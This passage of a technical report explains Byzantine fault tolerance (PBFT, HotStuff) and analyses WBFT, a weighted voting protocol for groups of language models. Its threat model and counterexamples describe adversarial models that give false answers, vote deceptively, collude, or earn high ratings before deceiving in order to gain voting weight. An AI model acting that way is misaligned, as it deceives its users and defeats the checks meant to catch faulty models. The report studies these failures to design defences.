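# Weighted Byzantine fault tolerance for networks of language models

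## Byzantine faults and the three phases of PBFT

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to agree on one result even when some of them crash, malfunction or send false messages. Computer scientists worked out the theory around 1980 for machines such as missile-defence computers. Blockchains, in which parties who do not trust one another keep a common ledger, later revived interest in it. Since 2024 researchers have also applied it to groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The most direct attempt is Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance (WBFT), which Luo, Sun and colleagues presented in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025). In WBFT a group of models votes on an answer to a user's question, and the votes of models with better ratings count for more.

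The older theory dealt with sensors and file servers, where every working machine should produce the same result. Language models raise the harder question of whether an answer the group agrees on is correct. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes PBFT, a protocol for ordinary computers. WBFT takes its structure from PBFT and inherits its guarantees and the assumptions behind them.

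### The generals

The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several generals surround a city and can talk only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors. The authors reduce the problem to a single commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, and they ask for two things:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

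A traitor may do anything, including sending "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to another. In computing, this is called a Byzantine fault. A crash is much easier to handle because a crashed machine does not send conflicting messages.

Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He must attack if the commander is loyal, so he must always follow the order he received directly. The same is true of Lieutenant 2, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger groups. If 3m generals could handle m traitors, then three generals could each simulate m of them and so handle one traitor,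 which is impossible. Handling m traitors therefore requires at least 3m + 1 generals.

Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant lies, he is outvoted two to one. If the commander lies and sends three different orders, all three lieutenants still hold the same three values, apply the same rule and reach the same decision, though it may be a poor one.

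### Safety, liveness and validity

An agreement protocol runs on a group of computers, called nodes, and should provide safety and liveness. A node is honest if it follows the protocol. Safety means that no two honest nodes ever decide differently, and liveness means that the group eventually decides. Neither property is much use alone. For example, a group that never decides anything is safe.

Guaranteeing both safety and liveness is difficult on a real network. Fischer and colleagues proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one node may fail, because the other nodes cannot tell a failed node from a slow one. Most later protocols adopt a middle ground called partial synchrony, which Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer defined in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). Messages eventually arrive within some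 time limit, but the nodes do not know the limit or, in the version more common today, do not know when it will begin to hold. PBFT remains safe however long messages take, and relies on the time limit only for liveness.

Validity is the rule for which values the group may decide on, and a valid value can still be false. Decentralized Thoughts (2025), a research blog on distributed computing, restates PBFT with a validity function that the nodes fix in advance and that defines an acceptable request. The function can check that a request is well formed and comes from an authorised client, but not that its contents are true. Castro and Liskov concede that a faulty client can write garbage into a shared file, and PBFT will then ensure that every honest node stores the same data. Lamport and colleagues had made the same point about a broken sensor, where their method ensures only that all processors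 use the same reading.

### Why one fault takes four nodes

If a network has n nodes and at most f of them are faulty, it must be able to act after hearing from n − f nodes, because the faulty ones may never answer. A quorum, meaning a set of votes large enough to decide, therefore has n − f members.

Now take any two quorums, perhaps one that voted for x and another that voted for y. They have 2(n − f) members between them, drawn from only n nodes, so they share at least

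2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

nodes. Up to f of these may be liars who voted both ways. If at least one shared node is honest, the contradiction cannot happen, since an honest node votes only once. That requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. At the minimum size, n = 3f + 1, a quorum has 2f + 1 members and two quorums share at least f + 1.

With f = 1 there are four nodes and a quorum is three. Any two quorums share at least two nodes, of which one may be faulty. With f = 2 there are seven nodes and a quorum is five, so any two quorums share at least three nodes, of which two may be faulty. With only six nodes, two quorums of four may share just two nodes, and both could be faulty, so the overlap is no longer guaranteed to include a correct node.

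Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, explain why PBFT needs 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones. The f nodes that did not answer in time may be honest but slow. All f faulty nodes are then among those that answered, and the honest answers must still outnumber theirs.

PBFT needs 3f + 1 nodes, even though its messages are signed, because a node on the internet can't tell whether a message is missing or just late. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed orders let any number of generals handle any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport what the commander said. But their proof assumes that a lieutenant can tell when a message is missing.

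The designer also chooses f, and the guarantees no longer hold if more than f nodes are faulty.

### One request, four nodes

PBFT relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the text. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Node 1 can therefore forward node 2's signed vote to node 3 as proof of that vote. In their software, Castro and Liskov replaced most signatures with message authentication codes, which two nodes compute from a shared secret. These codes are about a thousand times faster to compute, but a node cannot use them to prove to a third party who sent a message.

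This example has nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3, with f = 1 and node 3 faulty. PBFT runs in numbered periods called views, and the leader of view v is node v mod n. Node 0 therefore leads view 0, and the other nodes are its followers.

A client, say a user's laptop, sends node 0 a signed request to carry out an operation. The request includes a timestamp so that the nodes do not carry it out twice.

Node 0 gives the request the next free sequence number, say 7, and sends the followers the request along with a pre-prepare message containing the view number, the sequence number and the request's digest. A follower accepts the message if the signatures are valid, the digest matches the request, the view is the current one, and the follower has not already accepted a different digest for number 7 in this view. The sequence number must also lie within a set window, so that a faulty leader cannot use up the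 available numbers by choosing a very large one.

Each follower that accepts sends a prepare message with the same details to all the other nodes. Nodes 1 and 2 do this. Node 3 may stay silent or send a prepare message with a different digest, which the others will not count. A node is "prepared" once it holds the request, the pre-prepare and 2f matching prepares (two in this case) from different followers. The pre-prepare counts as the leader's vote, so three nodes, a quorum, have now voted for the assignment.

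The prepare phase ensures that, within one view, no two honest nodes can become prepared for different requests under the same number. Suppose node 0 is a faulty leader and sends request A to node 1 but request B to nodes 2 and 3, both as number 7. Request B can reach the required three backers, node 0 and the two followers that received it. Request A can have at most two, node 0 and node 1.

A prepared node then sends a commit message to all the others. Once it has collected 2f + 1 = 3 commits, including its own, and has carried out requests 1 to 6, it carries out request 7. Nodes 0, 1 and 2 send three commits in total, which is enough even though node 3 sends none.

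Finally, each node sends its result directly to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 = 2 nodes have reported it. At most one node is faulty, so at least one of those two is honest. If node 3 reports a false result, the client won't accept it because no other node will report the same one.

(The database protocol known as three-phase commit is a different thing: it coordinates whether a transaction goes through at several sites, and it does not tolerate nodes that lie.)

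### When the leader changes

The commit phase is needed because a prepared node should not act on request 7 at once. The node has evidence that a quorum accepted the request, but the other nodes may not have that evidence.

Suppose PBFT had no commit phase. Node 2 receives all the prepare messages, becomes prepared and executes request x as number 7. The network delays the copies meant for nodes 0 and 1, so neither becomes prepared, and then it disconnects node 2. The remaining nodes abandon the view, and node 1 becomes leader. It receives messages from nodes 0 and 3 and checks its own records. Nodes 0 and 1 have no proof that x gathered a quorum, and node 3, which is faulty, could hide any proof it had. So node 1 assigns number 7 to another request, y, and three nodes confirm it. Node 2 has executed x where the others execute y, which violates safety.

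In larger groups, too, a new leader cannot reliably work out what happened from the nodes' single votes. Suppose two of seven nodes are faulty, including the leader, which proposes x to three honest nodes and y to the other two. One of the three counts votes for x from its own trio and both faulty nodes, which makes a quorum of five. It acts on x and then drops off the network. The next leader may hear from one honest node that voted for x, two that voted for y, and the two faulty nodes, which now claim to have voted for y. Proposal x then appears to have lost, although a node has already acted on it.

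The commit phase closes this gap by making each node wait to act until 2f + 1 nodes have announced that they are prepared. At least f + 1 of those are honest and hold the proof, so at most 2f nodes might lack it or hide it. A new leader must hear from 2f + 1 nodes, so at least one of them will be an honest node with the proof.

PBFT replaces a leader through a view change. A follower starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the follower has carried out the request, it stops taking part in the current view and sends everyone a view-change message with proofs for the requests it had prepared. The next leader collects a quorum of these messages and proposes each proven request again under its old number, filling any gaps with null requests that do nothing. It must send the evidence with its proposals. The followers repeat the calculation and reject a leader that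 has left something out.

View changes give PBFT its liveness. The timeout doubles with each failed attempt, so it eventually exceeds the network's delays. Leadership rotates, so faulty nodes can lead for at most f views in a row. Faulty followers cannot force a view change on their own, because at least f + 1 nodes must request one.

This is also the part that designers most easily get wrong. Castro and Liskov reported in 1999 that a file system running on PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary unreplicated one, but that figure is for normal operation. Their software did not yet implement view changes, although they had formalised the complete algorithm and proved it correct. Lamport and colleagues had already warned that they knew of no area of computer science where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues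 (2026) used AI agents and the proof checker Lean to examine existing consensus protocols and found four previously unreported safety flaws, so a new protocol that resembles PBFT needs its own proof.

### Sending the votes through the leader

In PBFT every node sends its votes to every other node. If nothing goes wrong, the three phases take 2n(n − 1) messages, which is 24 for four nodes and 19,800 for a hundred. This growth hardly matters in the small groups that Castro and Liskov tested, but blockchain designers wanted hundreds of nodes or more.

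In *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018), each follower sends its vote only to the leader. The leader then has to prove to everyone that it received a quorum of votes. It could forward all 2f + 1 signatures to every follower, but then the amount of data would again grow with the square of n.

A threshold signature avoids this. The group has one public key, and each node holds a share of the matching private key. A node signs its vote with its share to produce a partial signature. Any 2f + 1 partial signatures on the same message combine into one short signature, which anyone can check against the public key. Even if all f faulty nodes pool their shares, they still need partial signatures from f + 1 honest nodes. A faulty leader can therefore withhold the votes and stall the group until the next view change, but it cannot forge a quorum.

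Each round of voting now takes one message to each follower and one back. HotStuff has three such rounds and a closing announcement, for a total of 7(n − 1) messages when a leader is already in place. That is 21 messages for four nodes and 693 for a hundred. The reduction is trivial at the sizes of most experiments with language models but large at blockchain scale, and it is larger still when a leader fails. Yin and colleagues calculate that nodes receive on the order of n³ signatures and authentication codes during a view change in PBFT, compared with the order of n in HotStuff.

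HotStuff's simpler view change requires an additional round of voting. The extra round lets a new leader continue from the most recent quorum proof it has seen, without sending every replica the reports it received from the others. HotStuff-2 later reported on Decentralized Thoughts (2023) that two rounds are enough. WBFT also uses two rounds. It routes votes through the leader, as HotStuff does, and the leader proves the outcome with a threshold signature.

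### The same input has to give the same output

All these votes settle which request comes seventh, not what its result is. Once the order is fixed, each node runs the program by itself. The results match because Castro and Liskov require all nodes to start in the same state and the program to be deterministic, meaning that the same operation in the same state always produces the same result. The client's rule also depends on this. Two matching replies guarantee a correct result only because an honest node's reply is whatever the program produces, which is correct by definition.

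Research on Byzantine faults has assumed determinism from the start. Lamport and colleagues wrote that majority voting makes a system reliable only if all the working processors produce the same output, and Burgelin and colleagues still define the replicated service as a deterministic machine.

Castro and Liskov did meet a mild exception in their file system, which records when each file last changed, because the nodes' clocks differ slightly. They let the leader choose the time and have the nodes agree on it together with the request. Where a service needs everyone's input, the leader collects 2f + 1 proposed values and all nodes apply the same rule to them, such as taking the median. Castro and Liskov caution that a faulty leader might send the same wrong value to everyone, so the nodes need a deterministic way to check whether a value is correct. This matters much more for language models,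 because such a check isn't hard to write for a clock reading, but it is hard to see what it would be for a piece of medical advice.

Language models break this assumption in ordinary use. Luo and colleagues observe that models with different training data and designs naturally give different answers to the same question, and they treat this as a reason to use several models. Even copies of one model can give different answers, because they usually pick their words partly at random. He and Yu (2026) argue in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* that such nodes can reason differently and still reach equally correct decisions, so requiring identical states would halt the group. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) treats it as an open question how far the classical guarantees carry over.

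Some differences between replies are only in wording. If three honest models answer "Canberra", "Canberra." and "It's Canberra", the texts have different digests, and a client waiting for two identical replies never gets them. Designers can compare meanings instead of texts, but they then have to trust whatever does the comparing. Other differences are real disagreements, such as over which of two treatments suits a patient, and PBFT's vote counting cannot then distinguish an honest minority from a faulty one. In a protocol for language models, the nodes have to vote on the answer itself. Quorum overlap still prevents the group from settling on two different answers, but an honest node's vote is now a judgement that can be wrong.

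## How the weighted protocol for language models works

In PBFT, every node has one vote. In *A Trustworthy Multi-LLM Network*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) used PBFT unchanged to let ten language models choose an answer together. In their example, a mobile network operator asks how to divide transmission power among its base stations so that phones do not connect to fake ones. They concluded that equal votes were unjustified, because some models answer better than others and some run on devices that an attacker may control. In the same month, largely the same group published WBFT, which gives each model a weight instead of an equal vote.

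Luo and colleagues want the user to receive the best available answer even if some models are malicious. They also want to avoid relying on a central server to pick the answer, since the server can fail or someone can attack it. The October 2025 journal version keeps the May preprint's protocol and adds a threat model and a use case about self-driving cars.

### Attacks and goals

An honest model, in the threat model, follows the protocol, answers as well as it can and votes according to its own judgement. An adversarial model may do anything, whether because an attacker controls it or because someone built it to deceive. Luo and colleagues list four attacks:

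- publishing false, biased or harmful answers;
- voting for bad answers or against good ones, or sending contradictory votes to different nodes;
- colluding, so that several adversarial models push the same bad answer;
- staying silent at critical moments to delay a decision.

The protocol has four stated goals, called correctness, liveness, integrity of response and trustworthiness. Correctness means that all honest models eventually agree on the same response, even if that response is false. This is close to what the older literature calls safety. Liveness has its usual meaning. Integrity means that the user receives the answer the group approved, unaltered.

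Only trustworthiness concerns the quality of the answer. The network should identify malicious or weak models and reduce their weight, so that it selects the most reliable answer. This depends on how well the models rate one another, not only on counting votes.

### How a leader weighs the other models

A user may put a question to any model in the network, and that model leads the round. The leader, model i, gives each model j the weight

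W(i, j) = αA(i, j) + βB(i, j), with α + β = 1.

A is model j's quality score divided by the sum of all the models' quality scores. B is calculated in the same way from the trust scores. A and B each add up to 1 across the models, so the weights do too. The designer sets α and β according to whether good answers or good behaviour should count for more.

Each leader keeps its own scores, so model 2 might carry a quarter of the vote when model 1 leads and a tenth when model 5 leads. The sum also includes the leader's vote, so the leader sets its own weight. Luo and colleagues don't cap that weight, so a leader that gave itself 0.7 could approve its own answer alone.

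Luo and colleagues took the first quality scores from human volunteers, because models that have never worked together have no information about each other. After each round, the leader may revise the scores based on the answers and votes it has received, but the paper gives no formula for the revision. A model receives the followers' answers only in the rounds it leads.

Trust scores are even harder, and Luo and colleagues leave them outside the scope of their study, pointing to existing reputation schemes for network nodes. They describe trust as the probability that a model behaves maliciously. Taken literally, that would reward malicious models, so the design makes sense only if a high score means a trustworthy model.

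Because the formula adds the two shares, a model with a trust score of zero can still have voting weight. With α = β = 0.5, it keeps half of its quality share, which may be large if the model is capable but dishonest. Luo and colleagues rely on a separate step to keep such models out of the vote.

### Which models vote

That step, Hierarchical Secure Clustering, sorts the models into K groups, each with one core node. Only the core nodes vote. The remaining models, called edge nodes, receive the result from their group's core node. Having fewer voters reduces the number of messages, which matters on the slow wireless links that Luo and colleagues have in mind.

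The protocol represents each model, relative to another, as a point on a plane. Its coordinates are its trust score T multiplied by ω and the delay L of its messages multiplied by 1 − ω, so ω sets the balance between trust and delay. A standard method, K-means++, then groups points that lie close together. It spreads out K starting centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats the last two steps. Luo and colleagues choose K by the elbow method, which stops adding groups when another would barely make them tighter, and they include a penalty meant to control the number of groups.

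The paper's own change is to weight the average that gives each group's centre. Each model counts in proportion to (T/L)^γ, where T is its trust score, L is its delay and γ is an adjustable exponent, so the centre moves towards trusted, fast models. For example, a model with a trust score of 0.9 and a delay of 0.1 seconds has a T/L of 9. A model that is equally trusted but three times slower has a ratio of 3, as does one that is equally fast but has a third of the trust. The first model counts three times as much as either of the others when γ = 1, and nine times as much when γ = 2.

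Each group's centre is a point, not a model, so presumably the model nearest to it becomes the core node, though the paper does not state this. Every model also has its own trust scores and delays, and the paper does not specify whose are used to form the groups.

Answer quality does not affect which models get to vote, so an excellent but slow model can lose its vote. Having fewer voters also means the network can tolerate fewer faults. Luo and colleagues let five of ten models vote in their tests. With equal votes, ten nodes can tolerate three faulty ones, while five can tolerate only one.

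The weight formula gives all n models weights that add up to 1, but the vote adds up the weights of only K models and compares the sum with two-thirds. If ten models had equal weights and five of them voted, even a unanimous vote would reach only 0.5. The leader must somehow rescale the voters' weights so that they add up to 1.

### From the question to the recorded answer

In the prepare phase, the leader writes an answer to the user's question and sends both to the followers. Each model has two pairs of keys, one for leading and one for following. The leader encrypts each copy with the receiving follower's public key, so nobody else can read it in transit.

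A follower decrypts its copy, checks that it is authentic and writes its own answer to the same question. It votes 0 if it rates its own answer higher than the one it received, and 1 otherwise. It then encrypts its vote and answer and sends them to the leader.

The leader adds up the weights of all the models that voted 1, including its own. If the total exceeds two-thirds, the leader produces a threshold signature as proof. Otherwise, the round ends. By then the leader has the followers' answers, including some that the followers rated above the leader's, but the protocol never puts them to a vote. Each round only accepts or rejects the leader's answer, although Luo and colleagues describe the aim as finding the best response among many.

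The driving use case is closer to a search. Cars from several manufacturers approach a pile-up, and each car's model proposes a plan for which cars brake and which change lanes. The fleet votes on these plans one at a time and adopts a plan that wins more than two-thirds of the weight. If voting stops there, the fleet never votes on a better plan further down the list.

In the commit phase, the leader sends the proof to all followers. Each follower checks the threshold signature and is also supposed to check that the leader is not Byzantine. If both checks succeed, the follower deletes the proof of the leader's previous answer to save storage and returns a confirmation. If a leader turns out to be malicious, the network advises the user to ask models on other devices.

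Once the confirmations also carry more than two-thirds of the weight, the leader puts the answer, its hash and a timestamp in a block and adds the block to its own chain. Anyone with the text can later use the hash to check that the group approved it. Each model extends its own chain with the answers approved while it was leader and stores copies of all the other chains.

Separate chains let several leaders work at once, but two users who ask two different models the same question may receive different answers, each properly approved and recorded. PBFT instead places all requests in a single order.

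Luo and colleagues save further time by pipelining, which means starting the prepare phase of one round while the commit phase of the previous round is still running. If each phase took one second, ten questions would take 11 seconds instead of 20. However, the weights may lag behind because a leader revises its scores after both phases, when the next round is already under way.

HotStuff, by Yin and colleagues, pipelines more tightly than WBFT. A single vote counts as a first-phase vote on the newest proposal and as a later-phase vote on the proposals before it. This works because each proposal extends an earlier one. In WBFT, a follower may reject the new answer and still confirm the old one, so it needs to send separate messages.

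### One round with five models

Suppose that five models vote, that α = β = 0.5, and that the user has asked model 1. Model 1 holds the following scores and calculates the weights from them.

| Model | Quality score | Quality share A | Trust score | Trust share B | Weight W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.257 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.229 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.200 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.222 |
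| 4 | 60 | 0.171 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.143 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.085 |

The quality scores add up to 350 and the trust scores to 3.7. Model 1's weight is therefore 0.5 × 90/350 + 0.5 × 0.9/3.7, or about 0.250.

Model 1 sends out its answer. Models 2 and 4 judge it at least as good as their own and vote 1, while models 3 and 5 judge it worse and vote 0. The weights of models 1, 2 and 4 add up to 0.250 + 0.236 + 0.207 = 0.693, which is more than two-thirds, so the answer passes. With equal weights, the three models would have only 0.6 of the vote, and the answer would fail.

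In the commit phase, the followers check the proof but do not judge the answer again, so model 3 can confirm an answer it voted against. If models 2, 3 and 4 confirm and model 5 does not respond, the leader has 0.915 of the weight and records the answer.

When model 1 leads, model 5's vote can never change the result. Model 1 and any two of models 2, 3 and 4 have a combined weight of at least 0.679, which is enough for approval. Model 1, model 5 and only one of the others have at most 0.571, which is not enough. The designers intend this if model 5 is malicious, but its dissent also has no effect if it is honest and the only model with the right answer. Requiring fewer models for approval also helps attackers who have earned good scores, because three of them can collude to approve anything, whereas equal votes would require four.

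An answer can also fail when no model misbehaves. Suppose the user had asked model 3, model 3 had used the same weights, and every model had judged the answers in line with the quality scores. Models 1 and 2 would rate their own answers higher and vote 0. Models 3, 4 and 5 have a combined weight of 0.514, so the round would end without a decision. Only questions put to model 1 or model 2 would lead to a decision.

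These weights use the raw quality scores, but Luo and colleagues first convert the volunteers' scores into numbers between 0 and 1, based on how far each model is above or below the average. For these five models, the conversion would raise model 1's weight to about 0.3 and cut model 5's to about 0.03. Models 1, 2 and 4 would together have about three-quarters of the weight. Changing β has a milder effect. With the raw scores, setting β to 0.6 lowers model 5's weight from 0.085 to 0.073.

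### WBFT beside PBFT

WBFT keeps PBFT's two rounds of voting but has no separate pre-prepare phase, because the leader sends its proposal as part of the prepare phase.

| Step | PBFT | WBFT |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The node whose turn it is | The model that the user asked |
| Proposal | A request with a sequence number | The question with the leader's answer |
| First vote | Followers send prepares to all nodes | Followers send the leader a 0 or 1 and their own answers |
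| Second vote | Nodes send commits to all other nodes | Followers confirm the proof to the leader |
| Who counts | Every node, up to 2f + 1 commits | The leader, up to more than two-thirds of the weight |
| Reply to the user | f + 1 matching results from different nodes | One answer, from the leader |
| Failed leader | View change after a timeout | No procedure given |

Followers in WBFT send their votes only to the leader, so its two phases take 4(n − 1) messages. With five models, that is 16 messages, compared with 40 in PBFT. This also prevents a follower from sending contradictory votes to different nodes, which is one of the attacks in the threat model. A faulty leader can still send different answers to different followers.

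Engineers had already used this pattern at a much larger scale. In *SBFT*, Golan Gueta, Abraham and colleagues (2018) ran a system with vote collectors and threshold signatures on 209 nodes spread around the world. The pattern saves messages but adds communication rounds. According to *On the Correctness of Speculative Consensus* (2022), routing both of PBFT's voting phases through one node requires five rounds before the nodes can carry out a request and inform the client.

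WBFT's two phases account for only four of those rounds. *LinSBFT* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a leader-based version of PBFT in which the leader combines the second set of votes into another certificate and sends it to everyone. A node treats the decision as final only when it holds that certificate. WBFT's leader learns that enough followers have confirmed, but the two algorithms include no step for informing the followers. Some such message must exist, because all models keep copies of the leader's chain and the edge nodes wait for the result.

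The missing view change is a bigger gap. PBFT's second vote exists largely to help the next leader, and WBFT keeps that vote, but Luo and colleagues don't explain how a new leader would use it. They mention delays from leader re-elections, but not who calls an election, how the models choose the winner or what happens to an answer that is partway through the protocol. Their liveness argument includes a retry in which the same leader proposes again after a longer wait, which may help when the network is slow but doesn't solve the problem of a bad leader.

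The two protocols also differ in when nodes delete old evidence. In Castro and Liskov's PBFT, a node may discard its records of past votes only after 2f + 1 nodes have signed a matching checkpoint, which is a summary of the current state. The node keeps the records until then because a later leader may need them. A WBFT follower deletes a leader's previous proof as soon as it has accepted the next one.

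If a PBFT client gets no reply, it sends its request to all the nodes. The followers pass the request to the leader and replace the leader if it still does not act. A WBFT user, by contrast, depends on the model it asked. The leader could attach the threshold signature to its reply so that the user could check that the group had approved the answer. Luo and colleagues do not describe this step, although integrity of response is one of their four goals.

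WBFT differs from PBFT most in what a vote means. A PBFT follower checks signatures, numbers and digests, while a WBFT follower judges quality, always by comparing a rival model's work with its own. Luo and colleagues give no common standard for this judgement.

A vote of 1 therefore means that the follower judges it cannot improve on the leader's answer, which may still be wrong. If the leader names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the followers make the same mistake, they all vote 1. An honest follower that overrates its own answer votes 0, and the leader cannot distinguish that vote from sabotage.

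### What a follower cannot check

A follower has to verify that the question and answer came from the leader. The paper describes encryption for this exchange but no ordinary signature. Encryption doesn't show who wrote a message, because anyone who knows the follower's public key can encrypt a message to it. At one point Luo and colleagues have the leader decrypt votes with the followers' public keys, which makes sense only as a signature check, so they may have meant every message to be signed.

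Luo and colleagues write that followers use threshold signatures to verify both the proof and that the leader is not Byzantine, but it is unclear how the second check would work. A valid threshold signature shows that enough nodes signed the same text, which does not establish that the leader's answer is honest or that the leader set the weights fairly. The followers also cannot repeat the leader's count, because the leader does not send them the weights in the published algorithms.

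A threshold signature does not quite fit the weighted vote. In HotStuff, every follower signs the same vote type, view number and proposal, so the partial signatures combine into one. A WBFT vote contains the follower's own answer, so votes differ between followers. To produce a threshold signature, the followers would also have to sign something they share, such as a digest of the leader's answer. This would also expose a leader that sent them different answers, because signatures on different digests do not combine.

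A threshold signature also counts signers, not weight, and Qi and colleagues note that the verifier need not know who signed. In the five-model example, models 1, 2 and 4 approve with 0.693 of the weight, while models 1, 2 and 5 have only 0.571. Both groups have three signers, so a threshold of three accepts both and a threshold of four rejects both.

Models with more weight could hold more shares of the signing key to get around this, but the shares would have to change with the weights, which in WBFT differ from leader to leader and may change every round. Qi and colleagues point out that creating such keys without a central authority takes a lot of communication, on the order of n³ transmissions in one common method. That could exceed the communication the protocol saves by routing votes through the leader.

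Luo and colleagues could run their tests without settling these points. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)* (2025), a survey that summarises WBFT, reports that the system ran on a single server, where Python code connected the models through their interfaces.

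## What the proofs guarantee when votes are weighted

Luo and colleagues offer proofs that WBFT never approves two conflicting answers, that its honest nodes end up with the same record, and that it eventually decides. All three proofs treat the models' votes as equal, but unequal votes change how many faults, and which faults, a group can survive.

### The two-thirds rule in terms of weight

Let the weights of all nodes add up to 1, and let a quorum be any set of nodes with more than two-thirds of the weight. Write w(Q) for the total weight of a set Q. Two quorums Q₁ and Q₂ have a combined weight of more than 4/3, but all the nodes together have only 1, so the nodes that belong to both must account for the excess:

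w(Q₁ ∩ Q₂) ≥ w(Q₁) + w(Q₂) − 1 > 1/3.

If the faulty nodes hold at most one-third of the weight, they cannot make up the whole overlap between two quorums, so at least one honest node is in both. An honest node votes for only one of two conflicting proposals, so the group cannot approve both. Liveness requires the faulty nodes to hold strictly less than one-third, because the honest nodes must be able to exceed two-thirds without them.

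This argument does not depend on the number of faulty nodes, so *The weighted Byzantine Agreement Problem* concludes that more than a third of the machines may fail, as long as they hold less than a third of the weight. Suppose three of seven nodes have a weight of 0.25 each and the other four have 0.0625 each. The system can tolerate faults in all four light nodes, whereas PBFT with seven nodes tolerates only two faults. But two faulty heavy nodes would hold half the weight and break the system, while PBFT would tolerate them. Weighting lets the system tolerate more of the failures the designer expects but fewer of the others, so it can do worse than PBFT if those expectations are wrong.

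### Where weighted voting comes from

Weighted voting predates the Byzantine generals problem. Gifford (1979), in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, gave each copy of a file a number of votes. A program needs r votes to read the file and w votes to write it, and r + w must exceed the total number of votes, so that every read reaches at least one up-to-date copy. In one of his examples, a nearby server has two votes and two distant servers have one each, with r = 2 and w = 3, so users can read from the nearby server alone.

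Gifford assumed that servers could become unavailable but would not return false data. If servers can return false data, having one server in common between two quorums is not enough. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, required every overlap between quorums to contain enough correct servers to keep the data consistent.

Later engineers used weights to make Byzantine agreement faster. *AWARE* (Berger, Reiser and colleagues, 2020) builds on WHEAT, a system by Sousa and Bessani that adds Δ spare nodes to the usual 3f + 1. The 2f best-connected nodes get 1 + Δ/f votes each and the others get one. With f = 1 and Δ = 1, two of the five nodes have two votes each, three have one, and a quorum is five of the seven votes. The two best-connected nodes and any third node form a quorum, whereas equal voting would need four of the five nodes.

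WHEAT allows unequal weights by adding Δ spare machines and limiting how heavy a node can become. It still tolerates any f faulty nodes, including the heaviest. Those f nodes hold at most f + Δ of the 3(f + Δ) + 1 votes, and a quorum requires 2(f + Δ) + 1. These are PBFT's formulas with f + Δ votes in place of f nodes.

Proof-of-stake blockchains use weighted voting most widely. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) explains that their nodes vote in proportion to the currency they have deposited and that a quorum needs two-thirds of the total weight, with equal votes as a special case. *Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) gives two reasons for weighting votes by deposit: an attacker gains nothing by registering the same deposit under many names, and people speculate that large depositors have more reason to follow the protocol.

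Neither reason carries over easily to WBFT. A deposit costs money and anyone can look it up, while a model's weight in WBFT is a leader's subjective rating of it. A malicious model could earn a high rating by answering well until a false answer would help an attacker.

### Seven models, one of them faulty

Luo and colleagues state WBFT's fault limit as a number of nodes, at most one-third of the total. The following counterexample and the other checks of WBFT below are this report's own analysis.

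Suppose seven models vote. Model 1 is faulty and has a weight of 0.4, and the other six are honest and have weights of 0.1 each. These weights result if a leader scores model 1 at 0.8 for both quality and trust and every other model at 0.2 for both. Only one of the seven models is faulty, which is well within the stated limit.

Model 1 can now support two conflicting answers. It has 0.7 of the weight, more than two-thirds, with either models 2, 3 and 4 or models 5, 6 and 7. The two quorums share 0.4 of the weight, as the formula requires, but all of it belongs to the faulty model, so both answers can pass without any honest model voting twice.

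Model 1 can also stop every decision by staying silent, because the six honest models have a combined weight of only 0.6. With seven nodes, PBFT would tolerate any two faulty ones.

A different threshold would not help. Chotkan, Nasrulin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication*, derive a quick test for any table of weights. Let W be the total weight and H the combined weight of the f heaviest nodes. A quorum threshold q keeps the system safe and able to decide, whichever f nodes are faulty, if

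(W + H)/2 < q ≤ W − H.

The upper limit lets the remaining nodes decide without the f heaviest, and the lower limit makes every overlap heavier than any f nodes. For the seven models with f = 1, q would have to be more than 0.7 and at most 0.6. The lower limit is sufficient but not necessary, so failing this test does not always rule a system out, but a direct check rules this one out too. The six honest models can decide alone only if q is at most 0.6, and at 0.6 model 1 needs only two honest partners to form each of its two quorums.

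A suitable threshold exists under this test only when the f heaviest nodes together hold less than a third of the total weight (3H < W). The five-model example, with weights from 0.085 to 0.250, meets this condition for one faulty node, as would five equal votes. More lopsided weights can fail it, and Luo and colleagues set no limit that would exclude them.

Limiting each model's weight is not enough if one attack can capture several models. Malkhi and Reiter warn that servers in the same place, or with the same hardware and software, may not fail independently. They therefore let the designer list the sets of servers that might fail together. If three models, each with 0.15 of the weight, run on one company's cloud account, a single stolen password gives an attacker 0.45 of the weight.

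### The proofs of agreement

Luo and colleagues begin by assuming n = 3f + 1 nodes, at most f of them Byzantine. Their first property, non-forking, is meant to exclude contradictory blocks in one leader's chain. (As written, it says that any two blocks by the same leader have the same height, which would limit every chain to a single block.) They suppose that two contradictory blocks each receive a vote weight of (2f + 1)/n and calculate the overlap:

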